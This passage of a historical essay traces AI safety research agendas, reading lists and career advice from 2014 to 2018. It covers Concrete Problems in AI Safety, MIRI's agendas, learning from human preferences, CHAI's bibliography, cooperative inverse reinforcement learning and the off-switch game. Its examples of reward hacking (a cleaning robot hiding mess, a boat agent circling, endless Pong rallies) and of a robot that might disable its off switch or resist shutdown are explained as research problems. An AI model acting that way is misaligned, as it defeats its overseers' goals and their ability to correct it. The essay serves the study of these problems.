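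*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately left superintelligence out of its argument. It argued that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and that people could discuss accidents well using the machine learning of the day. Chris Olah, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". That description presumably covers much of what newcomers had been reading.

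The paper uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example, and each of its five problems is a way the robot could go wrong.

*Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers rewarded it only for cleaning, so breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but could never list everything in an office that a robot might damage.

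*Reward hacking* could occur if the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess. The robot might switch off its vision, cover the mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of getting the robot to behave well when it can ask people only a few questions. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and people in the office would not put up with being asked about every object for long.

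*Safe exploration* means that a robot learning by trial and error should try different ways of mopping but not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

*Robustness to distributional shift* requires the robot to detect when its surroundings have changed, because habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems arise when designers write down the wrong goal. Scalable oversight is a problem even for designers who know the right goal, if checking whether the system has met it takes too much time or effort. The last two arise from how the system learns, even when the goal is right.

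The section on side effects shows how Amodei and colleagues worked. Since nobody can list everything a robot might break, they considered penalising change in general. The simplest penalty measures how far the room is from its starting state, but a robot with that penalty would try to stop anyone else from changing the room too. It is better to compare the room with how it would be if the robot had stood still. That doesn't always work either, because a robot carrying a heavy box can do harm by suddenly stopping. The result also depends on how the designers measure change, since a spinning fan is always changing by some measures and constant by others.

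"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising a robot's influence, meaning how much its choices could affect what happens next. One standard measure counts the bits of information that an agent's actions can pass to its surroundings. By that measure, control of a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash a vase in order to remove its option of smashing it later.

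These penalties don't solve the problem, and Amodei and colleagues did not claim that they did. But a student with a simulated room and an ordinary learning algorithm could test any of them within weeks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments for all five of its problems. Soares's readers in 2014 had no such experiments to try, because MIRI was looking for solutions that no real computer could run.

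Some of the five problems were newer than others. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed at length the sizable literature that already existed on safe exploration and distributional shift. It found much less work on side effects and reward hacking, and called its own suggestions for those two problems preliminary.

### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI had by then started to move in the same direction. On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of at least the next year on a new agenda about machine learning. In its earlier research, MIRI took no position on whether advanced AI would resemble the systems of the day. Progress in deep learning had now persuaded its researchers to ask what would happen if similar techniques led to general intelligence. Soares's critics had wanted him to take that possibility seriously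 eighteen months earlier. MIRI also gave the practical reason that such work would make it easier to collaborate with machine learning researchers.

The agenda itself, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), came out in July and described eight problems. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2016), which included a chart matching topics across this agenda, the 2014 one and *Concrete Problems*. Some of the matches are loose. The table below follows the chart except for corrigibility, which Taylor and colleagues describe as part of the eighth problem.

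| Problem | Example | Nearest topic in MIRI's 2014 agenda | Nearest topic in *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ask a person when the training examples don't settle the answer | Ambiguity identification | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | Answer questions as a particular person would | None | None |
| Informed oversight | Write a story and report which books it borrows from | None | Scalable oversight |
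| Generalizable environmental goals | Put a sandwich in the room, and not a picture of one in front of the camera | Realistic world-models | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | Make ordinary burritos, and not tiny ones because they are cheaper | None | None |
| Impact measures | Build a house without stripping the neighbours' houses for materials | Domesticity | Negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | Make 1,000 paperclips without using every resource on Earth to check the count | None | None |
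| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to cause or prevent one's own shutdown | Corrigibility | None |

Four of the eight therefore carry over from agent foundations. They come from the parts of the 2014 agenda about goals and mistakes, and from its section on realistic world-models, of which only the part about goals survived. Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection have no counterpart in either 2016 agenda. MIRI did not drop them, and said it would spend about half its time on each of its own two agendas. It also added the words "agent foundations" to the title of the 2014 agenda to distinguish the two.

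Taylor and colleagues introduced the problem of ambiguity with an old parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and the army's researchers then found that every picture of a Soviet tank had been taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one. The network had learned to tell the pictures apart by their brightness.

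KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning could avoid this mistake. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, and answers only when they all give the same answer. In the parable, "the label depends on the tank" and "the label depends on the brightness" both fit. They give different labels to an American tank in sunshine, so the learner asks a person. The learner asks only a limited number of questions, and under certain conditions it makes no critical errors. But researchers had efficient versions only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is correct.

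The sandwich example is closer to MIRI's older interests. Suppose the machine has seen one state of the world, *G*, in which there really is a sandwich in the room. It could describe any state *S* by a short list of features, *f*(*S*), and score the state by how near its features are to those of *G*:

U(*S*) = −‖*f*(*S*) − *f*(*G*)‖².

A printed picture of a sandwich may look like a real one to the camera until the camera moves. Taylor and colleagues suggested choosing features that predict what the machine would observe later, so that the picture gets a lower score than the sandwich. This fails if the machine connects its sensors to a virtual world that responds correctly to every camera movement. They suggested ruling out features that can change suddenly, because just before the machine enters the virtual world it can still detect that there is no sandwich. They admitted that the idea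 needed much more work.

Telling a machine to accept any plan that is good enough may not achieve mild optimization, because an extreme plan can also qualify. If the task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it finds may be to make as many as physically possible. Taylor had proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its possible actions and so rarely picks the most extreme one. The designers would still need a pool of actions in which a random choice is usually safe and the best 1% usually do the job, and nobody knew how to define such a pool.

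A newcomer who chose one of these problems would have had to learn some machine learning. Taylor and colleagues referred to then-current research on neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. But they approached the subject much as MIRI had before. They wanted guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and rejected solutions that would fail for machines far more capable than any that existed.

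MIRI said that agent foundations and *Concrete Problems* differed in where they started. Agent foundations started with the problems that people understood least, because those would probably need the most work and might change how researchers saw everything else. *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems that applied to existing systems, because those were the easiest to connect to what AI researchers were doing. A large field could do both, but a single student had to choose, and could test an idea from *Concrete Problems* much sooner.

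The overlap between the two 2016 agendas is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Taylor and colleagues thanked Christiano for seeding many of their ideas, especially informed oversight and human imitation, and to a lesser extent they thanked Amodei and Olah. All three co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Some of the matches in MIRI's chart probably exist because the same few people had been talking to each other.

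### Learning from comparisons

The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an experiment on one of the shared problems. They wanted to train a system on a goal that people can recognise but can't write down. Their example was scrambling an egg. It is hard to define a well-scrambled egg exactly in terms of a robot's sensors, and a slightly wrong definition can lead to reward hacking. Having a person score everything the robot does is impractical, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

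Christiano and colleagues had people train a second neural network to do the scoring. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system practises the task and tries to get as much predicted reward as possible from the scoring network.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. The person can also call them equal or say that they can't compare them.
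3. The scoring network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's answers.

To connect scores with answers, the researchers assumed that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips. If the totals are equal, this comes to 50%. If A is ahead by 1 it is about 73%, and if A is ahead by 2 it is about 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make slips even when the right answer is obvious.

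The first tests were on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. These already had a correct score, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to check the results. For most of the tasks, contractors made the comparisons after reading one or two sentences about what the system was supposed to do. They spent three to five seconds on each pair and 30 minutes to five hours on each task.

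With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the system did better than the standard method because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers ran each task only once with human answers, so small differences between tasks may not mean much.

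The researchers then tried behaviour that had no score. After they had made 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. This demonstrates the method's purpose better than the games do, because nobody had an obvious way to write a formula for a backflip.

The experiment also produced a small case of reward hacking. In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The scoring network then learned only part of what mattered in Pong, a simple tennis game. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long, repetitive rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

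The method was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the comparisons for one game would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25. Researchers later used this kind of training to teach language models to summarise text and follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) lists their papers alongside the 2017 one. The training became a standard step in making chatbots.

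### What Krakovna put in and left out

Victoria Krakovna's list of introductory resources reflects one experienced guide's view of these developments. FLI's copy is dated 29 February 2016, but it includes papers from 2017. One of them, the paper on human preferences, came out in June, so this version shows what Krakovna recommended in mid-2017 or later.

She recommended eight technical overviews. They include MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Concrete Problems*, MIRI's machine learning agenda, an FLI survey of research priorities and Steinhardt's essay. Below them are 18 more specialised works:

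| Krakovna's heading | Works |
|---|---|
| Value learning | 5 |
| Reward gaming and wireheading | 4 |
| Interruptibility and corrigibility | 4 |
| Scalable oversight | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

("Wireheading" is when a machine takes control of its own reward signal.) Only two of the 18, *Corrigibility* and *Logical Induction*, are papers from MIRI's agent foundations work. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is about logical uncertainty. None of the 18 is mainly about decision theory. A reader who wanted more could follow a link to MIRI's publications.

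Krakovna listed theoretical papers as well as practical ones. Under reward gaming, she included a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues which proves that a reinforcement learner can't overcome a corrupted reward signal without extra information. Under interruptibility, she included *The Off-Switch Game*, which works out when a robot would have an incentive to let a person turn it off. The practical works included a report by Amodei and Jack Clark on a system that was supposed to win a boat race but scored more by going in circles and hitting the same targets. Most of these works concern how a machine gets its goals from people and whether people can correct it. MIRI shared that concern, but had treated it as one part of a larger theory of reasoning.

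At the end of the list, Krakovna explained that she had left out "less neglected areas of the field", such as safe exploration, distributional shift, adversarial examples and interpretability. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a system, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. She referred readers to *Concrete Problems* and CHAI's bibliography for these topics.

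Three of the five concrete problems have no heading of their own in Krakovna's list. She covered side effects with a paper on low-impact AI under "Other", but left out safe exploration and distributional shift, the two for which Amodei and colleagues had found a sizable literature. As that note explains, she omitted them because other people were already working on them, not because she thought little of them. MIRI had left program verification out of its 2014 agenda for much the same reason.

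The note also limits what we can learn from counting the works on Krakovna's list. She was trying to direct newcomers to areas that were short of researchers, so her 18 works are a poor guide to what the field was doing, and they understate how much research on machine learning safety there was by 2017. Her aim doesn't explain why decision theory is missing, since it also had few researchers. She said only that she had chosen works for relevance or brevity.

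A topic could be less neglected and still be far from solved. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a later roadmap that Steinhardt and Schulman helped write, put robustness first among four problems that still needed research.

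## What did Berkeley's CHAI rank as essential reading?

Krakovna sent her readers to a bibliography from CHAI, the centre Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley. 80,000 Hours also recommended the bibliography, which it found more comprehensive and up to date than Leike's syllabus. In his newsletter, Jack Clark suggested taking its "200 AI resources" to a desert island.

Most newcomers have less time than that, so the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* gave each entry a priority from 1 (highest) to 5. Readers could set a threshold for the whole list or for a single category and hide everything below it. Earlier lists put some works before others, but none graded each work individually.

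The list has 14 categories. Four cover background (theory, introductions to AI, current methods and cybersecurity), though the compilers had not yet found anything for cybersecurity. One, which includes *Superintelligence*, covers broad perspectives on the problem. Seven cover open technical problems, and the last two cover cognitive science and moral theory.

### When CHAI made the list, and who helped

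The archived copy lists no date or compilers. Timelines dates the list to around December 2016. One entry is a paper that went online on 24 November 2016, and MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016), dated 13 December, announced that MIRI had "teamed up with a number of AI safety researchers" to help compile the readings. The compilers therefore probably finished between those two dates. No dated entry is later than 2016, so the copy is probably close to the first version, although CHAI could have changed some ratings afterwards.

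Andrew Critch, who was helping to launch CHAI at the time, seems to have been one of the compilers, because two entries shorten his name to "AC", as he might when referring to himself. Critch or another compiler called one paper "My favorite paper on safe exploration".

The copy also keeps ratings and titles only for works rated 1 or 2. For the rest, it has only authors and sometimes a comment, presumably because the page hid those works by default. We can see every work that got the top rating, but can't tell which of the others were rated 3 and which 5.

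### The eleven top-rated technical works

Eleven works in the technical categories have a rating of 1.

| Category | Aim | Works rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Systems that let people switch them off or redesign them | None |
| Foundational work | Theory that safety researchers may still need | *Logical Induction* (abridged) |
| Interactive AI | Keeping people involved while a system works | *Approval-Directed Agents* |
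| Preference inference | Learning what people want | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; *Ambitious vs. Narrow Value Learning* |
| Reward engineering | Rewards that lead to the behaviour people want | *ALBA* |
| Robustness | Performing well in new surroundings | *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*; *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* |
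| Transparency | Letting people understand what a system is doing | *Making Machine Learning Models Interpretable*; *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* |

Only *Logical Induction* comes from agent foundations. MIRI's researchers also wrote their 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and CHAI's own researchers wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Paul Christiano wrote three of the eleven, all blog posts, and co-wrote a fourth, *Concrete Problems*. *Approval-Directed Agents* proposes a machine that has no goal of its own and takes whichever action it expects a person would rate highest after thinking about it at length. *ALBA* is a plan for using such machines to train more capable ones. *Ambitious vs. Narrow Value Learning* argues that people had been too quick to dismiss the "narrow" kind, in which a machine learns what someone wants in a particular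 task without trying to work out everything they value.

The other four came from ordinary machine learning research. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* is about adversarial examples. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* shows how to generate the image that a network would most strongly label as, say, a goose, and how to map which parts of a photograph affected the network's answer.

The compilers seem to have used the top rating more for what to read first than for the best work. They called *Making Machine Learning Models Interpretable* "mainly interesting for its bibliography". They gave a 1 to the short version of *Logical Induction* and a lower rating to what is apparently the full version, a paper of well over 100 pages by the same five authors. They also gave only a 2 to the standard AI textbook, which Russell co-wrote.

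The background reading had moved further from MIRI's 2014 guide than the technical reading had. All nine background works rated 1 teach AI or machine learning, among them Andrew Ng's online course and the textbook *Deep Learning*. The textbook on mathematical logic was rated 2, and most of those on computability ranked lower. Soares had required both subjects in 2014. The compilers admitted they did not know what future AI systems would look like, but still wanted researchers to understand current methods well. Soares, just as unsure in 2014, had concluded that researchers could learn current methods later.

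### What logical induction achieves

When Yitang Zhang proved a result about the gaps between prime numbers, mathematicians had reason to feel more confident in the twin prime conjecture, a related claim he had not proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explained that standard probability theory gives no way to work out how much more confident they should have been, because it leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematical facts.

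Garrabrant and colleagues modelled a reasoner as a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability that it is true. A slow program keeps proving theorems. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares each day based on the prices. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

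That rule prevents many kinds of mistake. Suppose the reasoner kept the price of "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents, however large *n* became. A trader could sell it a share for each digit. After 1,000 digits the trader would have collected $200 and, if a tenth of the digits were 7s, paid out about $100. The trader could keep profiting this way forever, so a logical inductor can't keep its price at 20 cents. If no fast program can predict the late digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

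Or suppose a program will print one number, and the reasoner charges 70 cents for "it will print 0" and 70 cents for "it will print 1". A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.40 and will owe at most $1, so the reasoner has to lower the two prices until they add up to about $1 or less, possibly long before anyone has run the program. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls the theory the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, explains why the trader need not wait for a result. The rule values the trader's shares in every case that the theorems proved so far still allow, so even statements that nobody can ever prove or refute can have sensible prices.

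Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, listed twelve properties that people had wanted in a reasoner of this kind, some of them for decades. They designed only for a reasoner that a computer could run and traders could not exploit, and the other ten properties followed. One of these is that the reasoner expects its later opinions to be better than its present ones. They also built an example, showing that such a reasoner can exist.

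Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to select which questions to work on. Most of its good properties appear only in the long run, and the proofs give poor limits on how long that takes. A student could learn from it what good reasoning about mathematics might be, but was unlikely to be able to run it on anything useful.

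The other agent foundations works in the category got a 2 or less. The 2s included MIRI's 2014 agenda and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the paper that Soares's guide began the subject with. The paper by Bárász and colleagues, on programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other, and Rob Bensinger's posts on naturalized induction, a starting point in the first version of Soares's guide, got lower ratings.

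### Teaching a robot about staples

CHAI's own approach began with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out someone's goals by watching them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two problems with this method. The first is that a robot that watches you make your morning coffee and adopts your goals will want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having the robot want you to get what you want. The second, harder problem is that the method assumes you act as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been left on the heat.

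They therefore treated the situation as a two-player game. The person and the robot both get a score equal to the outcome's value to the person, but only the person knows how to work out that value. Both gain if the robot learns how, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to pay attention.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with office supplies. The person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The total is worth

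θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about paperclips. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that they like staples very slightly more. If they ignore the robot, they make two staples. The robot concludes that they prefer staples, but can't tell by how much, and makes 90 more. If they make one of each, the robot concludes that they care about both and makes 50 of each.

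- Two staples, then 90 staples: 92 × 0.51 = 46.92
- One of each, then 50 of each: 1 + 50 = 51

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Over both turns, someone who prefers staples gets 92 × (1 − θ) from making two staples and 51 from making one of each item. Someone who prefers paperclips gets 92θ from making two paperclips, so making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes the person is only maximising the reward from their own turn will misunderstand anyone who is trying to teach it.

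Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a program stood in for a person and steered a robot around a grid where some places were worth more than others. One version of the program went straight to the best place and stayed there, and another visited several good places to show the robot where they were. The robot did better on all three of their measures when the second version taught it. But no people took part, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well people would teach.

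The mathematics had a similar weakness. Finding the best pair of strategies assumes that someone can program both players, but nobody can program the person. Solving the game was also slow. Dhruv Malik and colleagues made it faster in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their game, a person and a robot cook together, and the person's best move is sometimes to wait, because picking up an ingredient might make the robot guess the wrong recipe. The researchers could solve larger games than before, but thought they were still far from solving the problem in the real world.

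### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

The same four researchers applied their approach to MIRI's shutdown-button problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which went online on 24 November. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

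Suppose the robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of old papers. It believes there is a 70% chance that this would be worth 10 to its owner, and a 30% chance that she needs something in the pile, in which case it would cost her 20. If she knows which is true and chooses sensibly, the robot's options are worth:

| Option | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Throw the papers out at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
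| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

The robot should wait, because if the owner switches it off, it learns that the plan was bad and is better off not carrying it out. It therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. MIRI had tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it wouldn't object to being switched off, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

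The owner may make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the chance that she makes the wrong choice. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*,

which beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It will then wait only if she makes mistakes less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely sure, it loses by waiting for anyone who could ever be wrong. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a slightly more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

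The robot is sometimes right not to wait. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot uncertain about everything, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

The result depends on the robot's doubts being reasonable. In *Progress Report*, an account of CHAI's first four years, Russell (2020) called the paper a partial solution because a robot that starts with the wrong assumptions may become wrongly certain that it knows what people want, and then resist being switched off. The original paper noted another gap. In the game, the robot can learn what its owner wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

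CHAI's compilers gave both *The Off-Switch Game* and MIRI's *Corrigibility* a 2, so the category closest to the popular fear of a machine that nobody can turn off has no top-rated work. They may have thought that nobody had yet written the paper a newcomer should read first.

### Why a university centre might choose this way

Doctoral students need a supervisor who will accept their topic, and then they need to publish. In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, written when CHAI was "just forming", Critch recalled that two years earlier it had been hard to find tenured professors willing to supervise a student in alignment. He now offered to find one for anybody who got into a suitable programme at Berkeley. These programmes included mathematics and logic, so he was not steering people away from theory.

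Russell reported that CHAI had sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream AI conferences, so that its ideas would not stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Someone who had worked through the top-rated background reading would have known the methods that reviewers at those conferences expected.

The off-switch game shows how quickly others could build on a problem of this kind. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) appeared nine months after the original paper and grew out of one of MIRI's MIRIx workshops. It dropped the original's convenient assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes, and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

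Work on decision theory could take longer to publish. Critch's paper on cooperation between programs, rated 2 on CHAI's list, extended the work of Bárász and colleagues to programs with limited computing power. Researchers at MIRI had guessed that the result was true, but Russell wrote that it was hard to prove with the rigour that peer review requires. Critch started the proof at MIRI and saw it through review at CHAI. He had a version online in 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the paper in 2019.

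The need to publish can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano's three posts were on a blog and still got a 1. The compilers also weren't hostile to MIRI, which had helped them and whose researchers' work appears in most of the technical categories. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) advertised a summer internship that it ran jointly with CHAI. Since the list doesn't name its compilers, we can't tell whether MIRI's people thought decision theory could wait or whether their colleagues overruled them.

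CHAI's professors also taught AI safety. Russell and Anca Dragan gave a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI in the spring of 2016, a few months before the centre opened. One of their students, Jaime Fisac, became interested in CHAI's work there and later helped write the 2018 paper about cooking. In the autumn of 2018, Critch, a former MIRI researcher, and Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, taught a Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. CHAI also remained interested in MIRI's subjects, and in 2020 Russell included a theory of embedded agency among its plans.

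## What did 80,000 Hours advise people who wanted to do technical work?

CHAI's bibliography listed what to study, but not which degree to take or who might hire the reader. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had been advising people on those questions since 2015. At first it looked for people who enjoyed mathematics and philosophy. By the end of 2018 it was telling some programmers to apply for jobs right away.

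### Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists

80,000 Hours gave early advice in *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), a summary of a longer career review. The charity's staff had spoken to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. They concluded that a good candidate would care strongly about the issues and enjoy both research and thinking about philosophical questions. For technical work, a candidate should also be able to do well in a top-20 master's or doctoral programme in computer science or mathematics. They called a doctorate a natural next step that people could sometimes skip. They warned that working on the subject carried some professional risk because most academics did not yet respect it.

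In April 2016 the charity released a "problem profile", its name for a report on how pressing a problem is and what people can do about it. The announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics. A year later, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, by the charity's director of research, Robert Wiblin (2017), left out philosophy and defined technical research as work in mathematics and AI. It put some philosophical questions, such as how people should choose a powerful machine's goals, under a separate heading for strategy and policy.

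Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. He guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%. If he meant 1% of the risk itself, a 5% chance would fall to 4.95%. That reduction is small, but doubling the effort would not have taken many recruits, since by his estimate fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem.

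He thought the field had more money than researchers, with a few exceptions such as MIRI, which was short of money because it could not get academic grants. The 2015 summary had also found that the shortage of researchers was worst at organisations with strong academic ties. A student who wanted to fill a gap therefore had a reason to prepare for work at a university or a company, even if MIRI's problems were just as important. A careers adviser has to consider who is hiring, which Soares and CHAI's compilers could mostly ignore.

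### Leike's syllabus

Wiblin sent readers who wanted to do technical research to the syllabus that Jan Leike had written for 80,000 Hours in August 2016. Leike did his doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, whose work on logical uncertainty MIRI's agenda had cited. Victoria Krakovna, Daniel Dewey and several machine learning researchers contributed to the syllabus or commented on it. The version online in August 2026 has later additions, including a line referring readers to CHAI, but the topics appear to be Leike's.

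He listed seven main topics and three that he called "more remotely related". The table gives the first textbook he recommended for each topic except philosophy.

| Topic | Textbook | Chapters recommended |
|---|---|---|
| **Main topics** | | |
| Machine learning | *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* | No selection given |
| Statistics | *All of Statistics* | 12 or more |
| Reinforcement learning | *Reinforcement Learning* | 7 |
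| Deep learning | *Deep Learning* | 12 |
| Classical AI | *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | 17 |
| Game theory | *An Introduction to Game Theory* | 9 |
| **More remotely related** | | |
| Automata and complexity | *Introduction to Automata Theory, Languages, and Computation* | 10 |
| Formal logic | *Computability and Logic* | 20 |
| Formal methods | *Principles of Cyber-Physical Systems* | 8 |

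Philosophy, the seventh main topic, was included because philosophers had started the discussion of AI safety and supplied some of the mental tools for thinking about superintelligent machines.

In 2014, Soares had included logic and computability in the basics but left out machine learning. Leike reversed these priorities, partly because he considered reinforcement learning "currently the most promising approach for general intelligence". Soares and his critics had disagreed in 2014 about whether future AI would work on the same principles as the systems people were already training. Leike thought it probably would, in which case students needed to learn those principles.

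Leike saw value in logic. He assigned students who chose the subject 20 chapters of *Computability and Logic*, more than from any other textbook in the table. He also told undergraduates to prefer mathematics and theoretical computer science to applied courses, and to attend any nearby MIRIx workshops. But decision theory had no heading in either group, so students would have met it mainly in the research agendas he recommended for later.

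In his advice on doctorates, Leike listed four research agendas: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research priorities by Russell and colleagues, and both of MIRI's agendas. Although two of the four were MIRI's, the recommended preparation for reading them was mostly not what MIRI had prescribed. Leike told students to take a doctorate in machine learning, reinforcement learning, statistics or a related subject, to become good at that first, and to turn to safety when they felt comfortable, perhaps in the last year or two. Someone who followed this advice and began a degree in 2016 might not have worked on a safety problem until well into the 2020s.

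Leike's list of places to apply for internships and doctorates has 19 entries, including Russell's group at Berkeley, Hutter's in Canberra, DeepMind and OpenAI, but not MIRI. The omission may not mean much, because Leike said the list was incomplete and MIRI did not award doctorates. The conferences he listed were all mainstream, and he advised students to submit to the best of them even if they expected to be rejected, because the comments would be more useful.

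A student who read only the recommended chapters for statistics, reinforcement learning, deep learning, classical AI and game theory would read 57 chapters, plus a machine learning textbook for which Leike didn't specify any. 80,000 Hours has since added an editor's note identifying six chapters of the statistics book as the most relevant, presumably because this was so much reading.

### Why Leike wanted people to take a doctorate

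Leike gave his reasons in March 2018, in the podcast episode *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). By then he had joined DeepMind's technical safety team and come to think that experiments were more valuable than the theory he had worked on before.

Leike told Wiblin that AI safety was not separate from AI, and that anyone who could do machine learning research already had the skills for safety research, because the problems were machine learning problems. One of his examples was the slightly altered image that fools a neural network. An attacker can make one without a copy of the network by training their own network on the same data and finding an alteration that fools it. The original network will often make the same mistake. Another example was reliability. If researchers train a system ten times, changing only the random numbers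 it starts from, some runs may turn out much better than others. Leike wanted methods that gave about the same result each time, even if their best result was lower.

He accepted that students could now learn a great deal without a university, since papers were free and there were good online courses on deep learning and reinforcement learning. But he thought none of this taught people how to do research, which meant finding a question, carrying out a project and explaining the result. He said employers like DeepMind cared about the skills that usually came with a doctorate, not the doctorate itself. In his experience, people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed, and many were in too much of a hurry to start on safety. He also thought some people worried too much that working on ordinary machine learning first would help make AI more powerful.

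A doctorate took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe after a master's degree. Competition for places was fierce, partly because so many professors had left for companies that fewer were left to supervise students.

Wiblin asked whether there were technical approaches other than machine learning. Leike named MIRI's work on reliable agents, and said the right background for it was probably a doctorate in logic. He thought the shortage of people with doctorates in machine learning was much more severe, and expected many technical safety researchers to work on machine learning over the next few years. He knew the job market well, but he was also recruiting for DeepMind, which was struggling to find people with a machine learning background who wanted to work on safety. He ended the interview by inviting listeners to join him there.

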